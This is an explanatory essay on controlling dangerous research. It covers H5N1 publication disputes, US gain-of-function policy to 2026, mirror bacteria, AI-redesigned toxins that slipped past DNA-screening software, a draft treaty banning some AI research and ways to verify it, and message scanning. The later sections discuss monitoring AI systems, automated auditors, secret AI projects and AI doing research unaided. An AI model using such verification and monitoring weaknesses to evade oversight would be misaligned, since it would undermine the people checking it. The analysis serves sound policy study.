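Biology has never had a born-secret rule, and biologists were the first to restrain their own research. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss DNA-splicing experiments that scientists had voluntarily paused. They agreed to resume most of them under safety measures matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned their advice into guidelines that still apply, though the agency proposes to replace them in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

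The Asilomar meeting dealt with accidents. It did not settle what to do about a result that might help someone cause harm deliberately, a problem scientists had to face in 2011.

### Two papers on bird flu

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported making versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often study in place of people. The researchers wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which changes health officials should look for in wild viruses. NIH had helped pay for both projects.

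Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to read the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Officials would give the full version to people who needed it, such as those tracking outbreaks.

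Nobody found a workable way for the government to share a paper with some foreigners and keep it from everyone else. Export controls and freedom-of-information law both made this hard. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favored publishing in full, after a delay. Some participants worried that countries supplying virus samples would stop if they could not see the results.

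On 30 March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revised papers made clearer that the viruses were less deadly to ferrets than many had assumed. The board had also heard new evidence that the details could help surveillance, and it no longer thought this information would immediately enable someone to cause a pandemic. One of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to NIH that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that outcome.

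The Dutch government separately objected that sending Fouchier's manuscript to an American journal was an export of sensitive technology, which required a license under European Union rules. Fouchier applied under protest in April and received the license within days. His employer sued to establish that basic research was exempt, and lost in 2013. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether he had needed a license.

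*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Flu researchers had announced a voluntary 60-day halt to this line of work in January 2012, but it lasted until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

The dispute delayed the papers by several months but kept nothing secret in the end. The board became involved only after reviewers and editors had read the manuscripts and Fouchier had described his result at a conference in Malta. American officials concluded that they should examine such work before funding it.

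### From a pause to a ban

The day before the board's second vote, the government issued a policy on dual-use research, which is done for a good purpose but has results that could be used to cause serious harm. The policy covered certain kinds of experiments on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. In 2014, government laboratories had a series of accidents. Workers at one sent out live anthrax they thought was dead, and researchers at another found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room. That October, the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to catch. Such experiments are often called gain-of-function research, although that term also covers a lot of harmless work.

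The pause ended in December 2017, when the US health department began reviewing such proposals itself. Funding agencies had to refer any project that they "reasonably anticipated" would create or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. New projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier were among the first to pass. The public learned of the approvals in 2019 from a reporter at *Science*.

After the COVID-19 pandemic and arguments over American funding for virus research in Wuhan, the White House issued a broader policy in May 2024. It combined the rules on dual-use research with those on enhanced pathogens and required special review for more experiments. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes the policy as narrower than an earlier draft. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus for clarity. Zimmer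 and Mueller (2024) report that he was disappointed by how little the public would learn about the risky projects.

That policy was due to start on 6 May 2025 but never really took effect. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. Two days later, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it was dropping its plans for applying the 2024 rules.

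The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and it uses seven outcomes instead of lists of pathogens. These include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, and bringing back an extinct one. Federal agencies may not fund a project that could cause serious harm to society and that either seeks such an outcome or runs a substantial risk of it. A project that only might lead to such an outcome needs a special review.

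Agencies had 120 days to explain how they would apply this, so NIH's deadline was mid-November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes, still included no NIH guidance on 24 November. NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until it set its requirements. By late 2026, those projects had therefore waited about 17 months for rules that would allow anyone to clear them.

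### Who decides?

Under the 2026 policy, a proposal goes through up to five steps:

1. The scientist who leads the project judges whether it might produce one of the seven outcomes, and signs a statement to that effect.
2. Her university or company certifies the application. If she has answered "possibly", a committee of at least five people there helps her weigh the risks and benefits and plan how to avoid a forbidden result.
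3. The funding agency checks the statements, including those of scientists who answered "no".
4. A single national board reviews the doubtful cases, if possible within 90 days, and makes a recommendation. Its members must include experts in biology, security and law enforcement, and the government must publish their names.
5. The agency decides whether to fund the project.

The national board is the main change. Previously, agencies or their parent department judged research that the agencies wanted to fund. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said that funding agencies would no longer grade their own homework, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of *Science*'s report on the policy.

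Most of the system still depends on the first step. A scientist who sees no danger will honestly answer "no", as the Australian mousepox researchers presumably would have. The policy therefore also requires her to keep checking as the work goes on. If the work meets the definition of banned research, she must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. If she fails to recognize and report such a result, she and her institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

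That penalty gives scientists a reason to avoid any research close to what the policy bans, and nobody is sure exactly what it bans. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Lipsitch as saying that officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy's purpose was to discourage all research on infectious disease. According to 虎嗅网, she also pointed out that scientists do experiments because they can't always predict the results. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the policy defined the banned categories so broadly that stopping the work would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

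Publication gets much less attention than funding. The policy suggests that journal editors consider reviewing risky manuscripts more strictly, but they are not required to.

### Which work escapes?

The US government controls this research mainly through its grants, so it has little control over work it doesn't pay for. In 2022, researchers at Boston University made a hybrid of two strains of the COVID-19 virus. Officials at the NIH institute that funded some of the laboratory's other work said they should have heard about the experiments beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and had no duty to tell them.

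The 2026 policy partly closes that gap. An institution that takes any federal money for life science must now look for dangerous work funded by others and report it annually. A company or foundation laboratory with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar rules. The U.S. Government concedes in a footnote that stopping all such work would require a new law.

The policy also does not cover research done entirely on computers, even to design new biological agents, unless the research involves a foreign person or institution on a government list. It applies once somebody proposes to make the design in a laboratory, but by then the design is already a file that anyone could copy.

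The largest gap in oversight is outside the United States. The Global Health Security Index, a survey of 195 countries, found in 2021 that 94 per cent had no national oversight of dual-use research. The United States can set conditions for the foreign laboratories it funds, but the new policy forbids funding research in "countries of concern" such as China. The ban keeps American money out of risky projects in those countries, but it also removes the main way American officials could influence how laboratories there work.

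### Three projects, then forty

There are few figures on how many projects these rules caught or stopped:

| Period | Rule | Projects known to be affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2017 | Pause on funding for some flu, SARS and MERS research | 21 halted, 10 of them later exempted |
| 2017–2025 | Department-level review before funding | 3 reviewed by January 2023 |
| 2025–2026 | Suspension under the executive order | 40 suspended, about half on tuberculosis |

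The figure of three comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. NIH had referred all three projects, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. The auditors could not tell whether very few scientists had proposed dangerous work in those five years or agencies had failed to refer it. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated", so each agency could read it differently and the health department could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should.

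The forty suspensions suggest the opposite mistake, stopping research that poses little danger. Some of the projects studied tuberculosis, which scientists don't usually consider a likely cause of a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics. Others studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses and did not use the viruses themselves, 虎嗅网 reports. If most of these projects were harmless, suspending them delayed useful research without making anyone safer.

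None of the figures shows whether oversight prevented an accident or an attack. The value of the research is also unclear. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found wide agreement that such experiments carry risks, but no agreement on how far they had led directly to vaccines or treatments. The health department counts its higher-risk projects and reports the number to other federal officials, but does not publish it. In 2023, GAO asked the department to define its terms and tell the public more about its reviews, but it had done neither by December 2025.

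The 2026 policy allows, but does not require, the national board to audit a random sample of up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists answered "no". These audits could help measure mistakes. If scientists submitted 10,000 such answers a year and 20 were wrong, auditing a quarter of them would turn up about five wrong answers, provided the auditors recognized them, and officials could infer that about 15 remained. No earlier American policy on this research included a comparable way to estimate how many dangerous projects reviewers missed.

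### Stopping mirror life before it exists

Mirror life is a better test of whether scientists can abandon a dangerous idea early, because nobody has made it yet. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses mostly left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use mostly right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars.

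In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so the defenses of people, animals and plants might miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. If it could find enough food, it might spread through much of the living world. The group thought making one was at least a decade away, and published a 299-page technical report explaining its reasoning.

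The signers included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter and the genome scientist Craig Venter. Kate Adamala, another signer, had been working toward a mirror cell and gave it up. The signers asked scientists not to make mirror organisms, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that the danger was not real. They wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue, because the body breaks these down slowly, which could make them good drugs.

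Anyone looking for a catastrophic weapon could learn from the warning that this might be one, which is an attention hazard. But it is hard to get a whole field to avoid a goal without naming it, and a warning ten years early leaves time to prepare defenses.

Scientists met again in 2025, including at the Pasteur Institute in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the US National Academies also took up the subject. Many participants agreed that researchers should stop short of making a mirror organism, but they disagreed about how far short. Much of the argument concerned a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that cells use to make proteins. It could make mirror drugs much easier to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell.

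Some scientists think even the general warning came too soon. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, compared it to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime 30 years later. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory builds mirror versions of molecular machinery, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a mirror cell was still far off and that work on the molecules should continue.

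The American policy of July 2026 bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms, which it classes as banned gain-of-function research. It does not mention ribosomes, so the harder argument about them remains open. 虎嗅网 reported that no government had yet outlawed the research by statute.

Scientists have so far given up little by holding off on mirror bacteria. Nobody had a finished bacterium to destroy or a paper to withhold, whereas the flu researchers of 2011 had results that they believed could save lives. Only a few laboratories could attempt a mirror cell, and they would have to solve many hard problems in view of other specialists. These conditions are close to ideal for controlling knowledge, but they will get worse if better tools make the remaining steps easier.

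### Restricting data instead of papers

In 2012 the NSABB's plan for a redacted paper failed partly because nobody could run a system for sharing the missing details. In 2025 *Science* published a paper that had such a system. In a project led from Microsoft, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues had used AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins, including toxins, on a computer. The software that DNA companies use to screen orders missed many of the new versions. The team worked privately with the software's makers to improve it, and the updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions judged most likely to work. The researchers did not make any of the toxins.

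Anyone can read the paper, but the sensitive data and methods are held back in tiers based on how dangerous they are. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit in Geneva, controls access. Applicants must say who they are, where they work and why they want the data. Experts assess each request, and those approved sign an agreement on how they will use what they receive. Because the nonprofit is private, it avoids the freedom-of-information problem that American officials had in 2012.

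This arrangement suits material that few people need and nobody needs urgently. It would have suited the flu papers less well, since health officials in many countries might have wanted the details at once. It also can't stop other researchers from repeating the work with similar AI tools, so it mainly gives DNA companies time to update their software.

DNA screening controls what people make rather than what they know. A company compares each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins and checks who the customer is. Starting in July 2027, NIH guidance issued in November 2026 will require NIH-funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that meet a federal screening standard. The rule for benchtop DNA machines follows in October 2027, Harvard Medical School reports. The policy doesn't cover buyers without federal money. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers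 federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative urges Congress to include them.

Other researchers want to restrict some of the data used to train AI models for biology. In *Science* in February 2026, Jassi Pannu, Doni Bloomfield and colleagues proposed "biosecurity data levels", modeled on laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would stay open. The tightest controls would apply to a small amount of new data that could teach a model how changes in a virus's genes alter dangerous traits, such as how easily it spreads. Approved scientists could still use this data under supervision.

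Data of this kind is easier to control than an idea because people can't rediscover it by thinking. Someone has to run thousands of measurements in a suitable laboratory, and a funder can attach conditions before the work begins. But data that is already published will stay available, and laboratories in other countries can make the same measurements and post the results. The same data would help people design vaccines and spot dangerous new strains, so every restriction slows some defensive work too.

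## What would a ban on some AI research require watching?

American officials control risky biology research mainly through grants, but the leading AI companies pay for their own research. Limiting that research would take a law, plus a treaty to hold rival countries to the same limits. The most developed draft of such a treaty is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. They concede that the political will for it does not exist yet.

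Most of the draft concerns chips. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone using more than 10²² would need permission. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored data center. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Smaller clusters could go unmonitored because even 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

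### Why limit research at all?

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think limits on chips would fail without such restrictions because developers can also make AI more capable with better methods. They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, which is one of the lower estimates. To keep that capability out of reach, governments would have to cut the 16-chip limit at the same rate. The limit would drop below a single H100 within three years, and to the power of an ordinary personal computer in about four or five. Scher and colleagues are not sure that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

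They also worry about single discoveries. They estimate that the Transformer was worth about two years of ordinary progress, and another jump like that could come with little warning. Someone might also develop a different kind of AI that needs far fewer chips. A ban that stopped nine-tenths of research would greatly slow steady progress but could still miss the person who makes the big discovery.

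### What the draft forbids

Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would make it significantly more capable or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- ways to train a model across scattered computers outside the monitored data centers, or to get around the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

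Chip research is on the list because more efficient chips would make a secret data center easier to hide, and new manufacturing methods might produce chips that nobody tracks. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars, would stay legal.

An international office, the Research Controls division, would sort restricted research into controlled and banned work. Scientists could continue controlled research if their government monitored it and let the office review it. Governments would have to stop banned research and avoid assisting it in any way. The draft counts funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing as assistance. If a country wrote that into its own law, a professor could commit an offense by explaining a banned method to her students.

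The head of the treaty's technical body could change the boundary of the banned research immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China, which would jointly run the treaty, both approved it.

### Keeping track of researchers

Under Article IX, each country would have an agency stay in touch with researchers working near the restricted areas, tell them where the boundary is, and punish those who cross it. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

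Countries would not trust one another's claims of compliance, so the draft treaty suggests three ways to check. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to do restricted work or who now do closely related work. The Research Controls division could track where those researchers work. The United States and China could also place auditors inside high-risk organizations, such as former AI companies. The precedent for tracking jobs is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. Scher and colleagues think similar incentives could help researchers who lose their jobs because of the treaty.

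An honest scientist might also discover a banned method by accident. Her country would need a secure way for her to report it and for officials to contain it, though Article IX does not guarantee her immunity from punishment. The report would then go to the Research Controls division, where every member country has a representative. Article X also requires the technical body to give everything it receives to the United States and China. Dangerous discoveries would therefore reach the two governments best able to use them, even if one of them was cheating on the treaty.

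### Twenty-eight ways to check

In June 2026 Scher published a catalog of ways to verify a research ban, without taking a position on exactly what the ban should cover. He considers three kinds of possible violator. The first is a government running a secret project with its own hidden data centers. The second is an established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which is highly skilled but generally law-abiding, and inspectors know where to find it. The third is rogue academics with few resources, who would probably make progress slowly unless they found a new kind of AI.

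| What the checks cover | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organizations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers |
| Chips in monitored data centers | 5 | Inspecting training code, scanning what people ask AI models to do |
| Spread of dangerous methods and models | 3 | Keeping algorithms secret, preventing AI that can do AI research |

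Scher thinks the number of relevant people is manageable. The top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. He considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate, which is fewer than the number of biology degrees American universities award in a year.

He also expects the law itself to deter much of the research, since most people and companies avoid crimes and investors avoid illegal businesses. He guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a gain that now takes one year would take between 10 and 100 years. Progress would probably slow less than that, because the people who carried on might be unusually determined and could have AI systems to help them.

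Monitoring would be weakest against small hidden clusters, because eight H100s are enough to test many new ideas, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

### How four of the checks would work

Whistleblowers would be among the best sources on secret projects. Suppose an engineer learns that her government is running one. She reports it through an anonymous channel, and intelligence agencies look for supporting evidence, such as chip purchases or unusual electricity use. Another country then requests a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the United States and China both agree, the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Member countries would offer the engineer and her family asylum, and no confidentiality agreement could be enforced against her.

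Scher wants to add strong incentives for informants, possibly including money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret state project might never pay a fine, so the rewards would need another source of funding. The draft treaty only raises payment as a possibility, because it might look like bribing citizens to betray their countries. A bigger problem is that the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites. Scher suggests instead using search warrants from an international judge whom the host country has accepted.

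Prior review would apply to organizations that have declared themselves high-risk. Before starting a project, researchers would register a plan, and officials or software would check whether it came too close to restricted work. When the project ended, the same authority would check the results before anyone published them. Scher thinks registering plans would mainly prevent accidents. It would also remove an excuse, since a researcher caught doing banned work either had approval, which means the reviewers made a mistake, or had skipped registration, which is a clear violation.

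With automated code review, an AI system would read all the code that a declared organization writes, and perhaps its experiment logs and internal documents. It would report only what matters for the treaty, such as the presence of a new training algorithm, so human inspectors would not need to see the code. The hard part is proving to the inspectors that the AI system has read everything, including code the organization would rather hide.

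As a last check, anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to submit the code and data and estimate the compute in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the data center would compare the code with a list of approved techniques, and the run could start only if both countries' inspectors signed off. This would make it hard for someone who had developed a new method in secret to use it on the world's largest clusters. A violator might still use the secret method to produce better training data, then train on that data with approved techniques. Scher warns that improvements in data could be difficult to detect.

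### A researcher with eight chips

A researcher who thinks of a new training method would be allowed to own eight H100s, since the limit is sixteen. On the draft's assumptions, those chips would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴.

| Stage | What could reveal the work |
|---|---|
| She has the idea | Her own answers, if officials interview her |
| She buys the chips | A sales record, although the purchase is legal |
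| She runs small tests at home | A colleague she has told, or the provider of an AI system she has used |
| She wants a run above 10²² FLOP on a monitored cluster | The code inspection, before the run starts |
| She posts the method online | Anyone who reads it, but by then it has spread |
| She offers it to a secret project | An informant, a spy or a sting operation |

Her chips would draw about 5.6 kilowatts, roughly as much as four electric heaters, so her electricity use would hardly stand out. If she worked for a declared company, reviewers might catch her on the first day, but only if she registered the plan or used a work computer. If she worked at home, the treaty is designed to leave her alone until she wants more computing power.

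Whether inspectors see a researcher's code soon enough depends on her method. If its benefit grows with scale, as the Transformer's did, she will learn little from small tests. She will need a big cluster, so inspectors will see her code before she knows how good the idea is. If the method works just as well on eight chips, she could finish her research without being inspected.

### Companies already hide their methods

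AI companies control some knowledge for commercial reasons. METR's study of research at Anthropic was heavily redacted. METR could say whether its findings depended on the missing material, but some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid. Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In that review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

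In late November 2026, the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company would not give the committee the redacted information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Company secrecy slows the spread of dangerous methods even without a law. Scher thinks that if companies stopped publishing and leaking, outsiders would know only what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier. But he adds that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge.

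The same secrecy would make a treaty harder to verify. Under the draft, a company that will not show a British committee a full report would have to show its training code to Chinese inspectors. Automated review might make that unnecessary, but in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) thought automated auditors lacked even working prototypes. They saw no technical obstacle to tracking key researchers. AI tools that review code have become more common since then, though companies mostly use them to find bugs and security flaws. Governments could therefore start tracking researchers well before they had a reliable way to check code without exposing it to inspectors.

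### An uncertain boundary

Much of Article VIII depends on what counts as a "significant" or "dramatic" improvement. A faster way to train a model of proteins might also train a chatbot faster, and its inventor might not know until she tried it. Scher and colleagues say the Research Controls division could settle such questions as they arise, much as an American agency decides the limits of nuclear secrecy. That would help less with new methods than with ones people already understand, since even specialists struggle to predict which ideas will work.

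A ban on all new training would be easier to enforce, because inspectors would only have to tell training apart from the ordinary use of finished models. But it would also outlaw the medical and scientific models that the treaty is meant to protect.

### Abuse by governments

Scher calls misuse a major risk. Without adequate safeguards, he writes, officials could use these mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower channels carry little of this risk, but monitoring software and lists of researchers carry much more. He also includes polygraphs among the mechanisms, though scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. A test that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 30,000 honest researchers would put 1,500 of them under suspicion.

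Scher and colleagues reply that having no treaty would be worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They also propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Their comparison will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon. For anyone else, the harm is more certain than the benefit, because governments would gain the power to track and question scientists as soon as the treaty took effect.

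Safeguards for the interviews are hard to design. A researcher's own government could supervise her interview to protect her from foreign officials. But if she worked on a secret state project, she would be answering in front of the people who ran it.

### Scientists abroad and secret state projects

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett writes that interviews and tracking would fail if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate. Treaty members could respond by denying those countries chips, imposing sanctions and, as a last resort, attacking their data centers. Such pressure works best against projects that need a lot of hardware. It can't undo a discovery, and Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

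Even if no country runs a secret research project, each still has to convince its rivals of that. A government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centers will probably keep them out of classified research too. Barnett sees some hope because few people can advance the frontier, and a government would struggle to recruit many of them unnoticed. He also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust.

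### Research on toy models

Neither answer helps much if the decisive idea comes from a few people with ordinary computers. Byrnes expects something like this and doubts that anyone will regulate such research. Scher and colleagues accept part of his argument, conceding that work on new kinds of AI might involve only a few researchers and common hardware, and that verifying a ban would be a complex, continuing effort.

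They would keep the option of extending the ban to other fields that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, such as brain-inspired AI and connectomics (the mapping of connections between nerve cells). An agency that took this option seriously would have to watch AI researchers and some neuroscientists, including those who study the brain for medical reasons and have never trained a large model.

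### When AI systems do the research

Tracking people works only while AI research needs them. According to White, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and estimated, with much uncertainty, that AI caused most of the speed-up. If AI systems can do the research by themselves, a secret project will no longer have to recruit experts whose absence others might notice. Scher writes that it would then need only computing power.

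He sees one advantage in this, since closely monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring a person. Governments could let chips run only approved models, or require software that scans every request and answer for banned research. But a finished model needs few chips to run, so the scanning would have to cover nearly every cluster that could run a capable one. It would also have to cover everyone who uses those models, because finding the requests that concern AI research requires examining all of them.

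## Would private conversations have to be read?

Monitoring publications finds only people who want to publish. Gregory Breit's committee could hold back papers on fission because physicists had submitted them for publication. Aum Shinrikyo sent nothing to a journal, and a state building a superintelligence in secret would not either. Such groups leave traces mainly in what they buy, what they say to one another and what they ask AI systems.

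If the police already suspect someone, they can get a warrant and read that person's messages. To find a plotter nobody suspects, they would have to search everyone's messages. Software could do most of the reading, but people would still have to look at whatever it flagged.

### The high-tech panopticon

The most thorough search might look like Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and with cameras pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, which AI systems interpret in real time. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors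 of their own, which include most buildings.

Bostrom adds some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate body parts, and it can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. AI systems and people watch the officers for abuse.

Nick Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion. The $140 is an example rather than an estimate of the equipment's actual cost. He thinks the system would probably pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

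Bostrom uses the panopticon to illustrate what it might take to stop people from using an easily made weapon once the method was known. He doesn't propose building it, and he warns that it could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. But he also argues that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, other countries could not accept a state's refusal to adopt such surveillance on the grounds that its constitution protected privacy. He expects that after easy nukes had destroyed a few cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is undeterrable, as he guesses, that would mean about 800,000 innocent prisoners worldwide.

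A camera might recognize someone assembling Bostrom's imaginary bomb, but someone inventing a new way to train AI looks like anyone else typing at a computer. The system would have to read and interpret what is on the screen.

### Matching a file or understanding an idea

Software can find a known file without understanding it. Analysts confirm that an image shows child sexual abuse, and a program computes a short numerical fingerprint of it, called a hash. A messaging company can then compare the hash of each image its users send with a list of hashes of confirmed images. DNA companies do something similar when they compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms. Researchers can measure how often the software is wrong by running it on files they have already classified.

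A new idea has no fixed form that software could search for. People can express it in different words, in another language, or in a photo of a sketch. To detect it, software would have to understand everything people say and work out the implications, including those the speakers missed.

The European Union has argued for more than four years about searching private messages for child sexual abuse material, which is easier than searching them for dangerous ideas. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation, often called Chat Control, that would require online services to detect such material, even in end-to-end encrypted messages. Only the sender and recipient can read these messages, so the company that carries them can't search them on its servers. It could still use client-side scanning, in which the phone checks a photo or text before encrypting it.

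For now, scanning is voluntary. An interim regulation, valid until 3 April 2028, lets companies search messages without end-to-end encryption. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do this, according to Reuter (2026) in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. The member states and the European Parliament disagree about the permanent rules. At least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known and new abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community. Parliament wants searches to cover only known material and specific users. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament also insists on a judge's permission, and that the governments have apparently considered bypassing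 its negotiators.

By June 2026 the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. But a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the talks for the member states, would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning, Reuter reports. The negotiators are due to finish on 8 December 2026, but in early December they still disagreed on important points.

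### What the security researchers object to

By 1 December, 594 scientists and security researchers had signed an open letter against the proposal, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). They object even to matching known images, which they call "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed". They warn that attackers could trigger false matches against innocent people, and that an error rate of a few per cent would expose millions of users' private material. They support Parliament's position that only suspects identified by a judicial authority should have their messages searched. In *‘Danger to Democracy’*, Breyer quotes an earlier letter's claim that scanning on the device "inherently undermines" what end-to-end encryption is meant to guarantee.

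Child-protection groups dispute much of this. The Internet Watch Foundation says matching known images works, is already in use and preserves privacy. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* rejects the claim that client-side scanning acts like spyware, and notes that Apple already uses it to detect sensitive photos. The Centre is right that checking a photo doesn't by itself give an outsider access to the phone. But Apple's feature warns the person using the phone, whereas the scanning that researchers oppose could report that person to the authorities.

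Even a correct match can lead to the wrong person. In 2024, prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations because someone had hijacked the account holders' social media accounts and posted abuse material from them. A prosecutor had to read each referral before dropping it, and only thirteen prosecutors do this work. Vera Wilde describes the case in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Internet Policy Review, 2026).

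Wilde thinks the search for new images has a deeper flaw. She argues that nobody can establish its accuracy in advance, because that would mean testing software on material no one has seen. The state's experimental classifiers wrongly flagged 5 to 7 per cent of harmless files, even though investigators were using them on evidence already seized from suspects. Such programs can mistake a baby in a nappy, or flowers, for abuse.

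She goes too far in saying that research can't help. Developers can test a program on images they kept out of its training, and people can check what it flags later. In November 2026, OpenAI released a tool that flagged 48 per cent fewer images than its old one while finding about as many abusive ones, so nearly half of the old tool's flags were probably false alarms. At fal, an AI company that tried the new tool, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the tool's high-confidence flags as new abuse material, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). But checking flagged images doesn't reveal how many abusive images the tool missed, and criminals will adapt to it.

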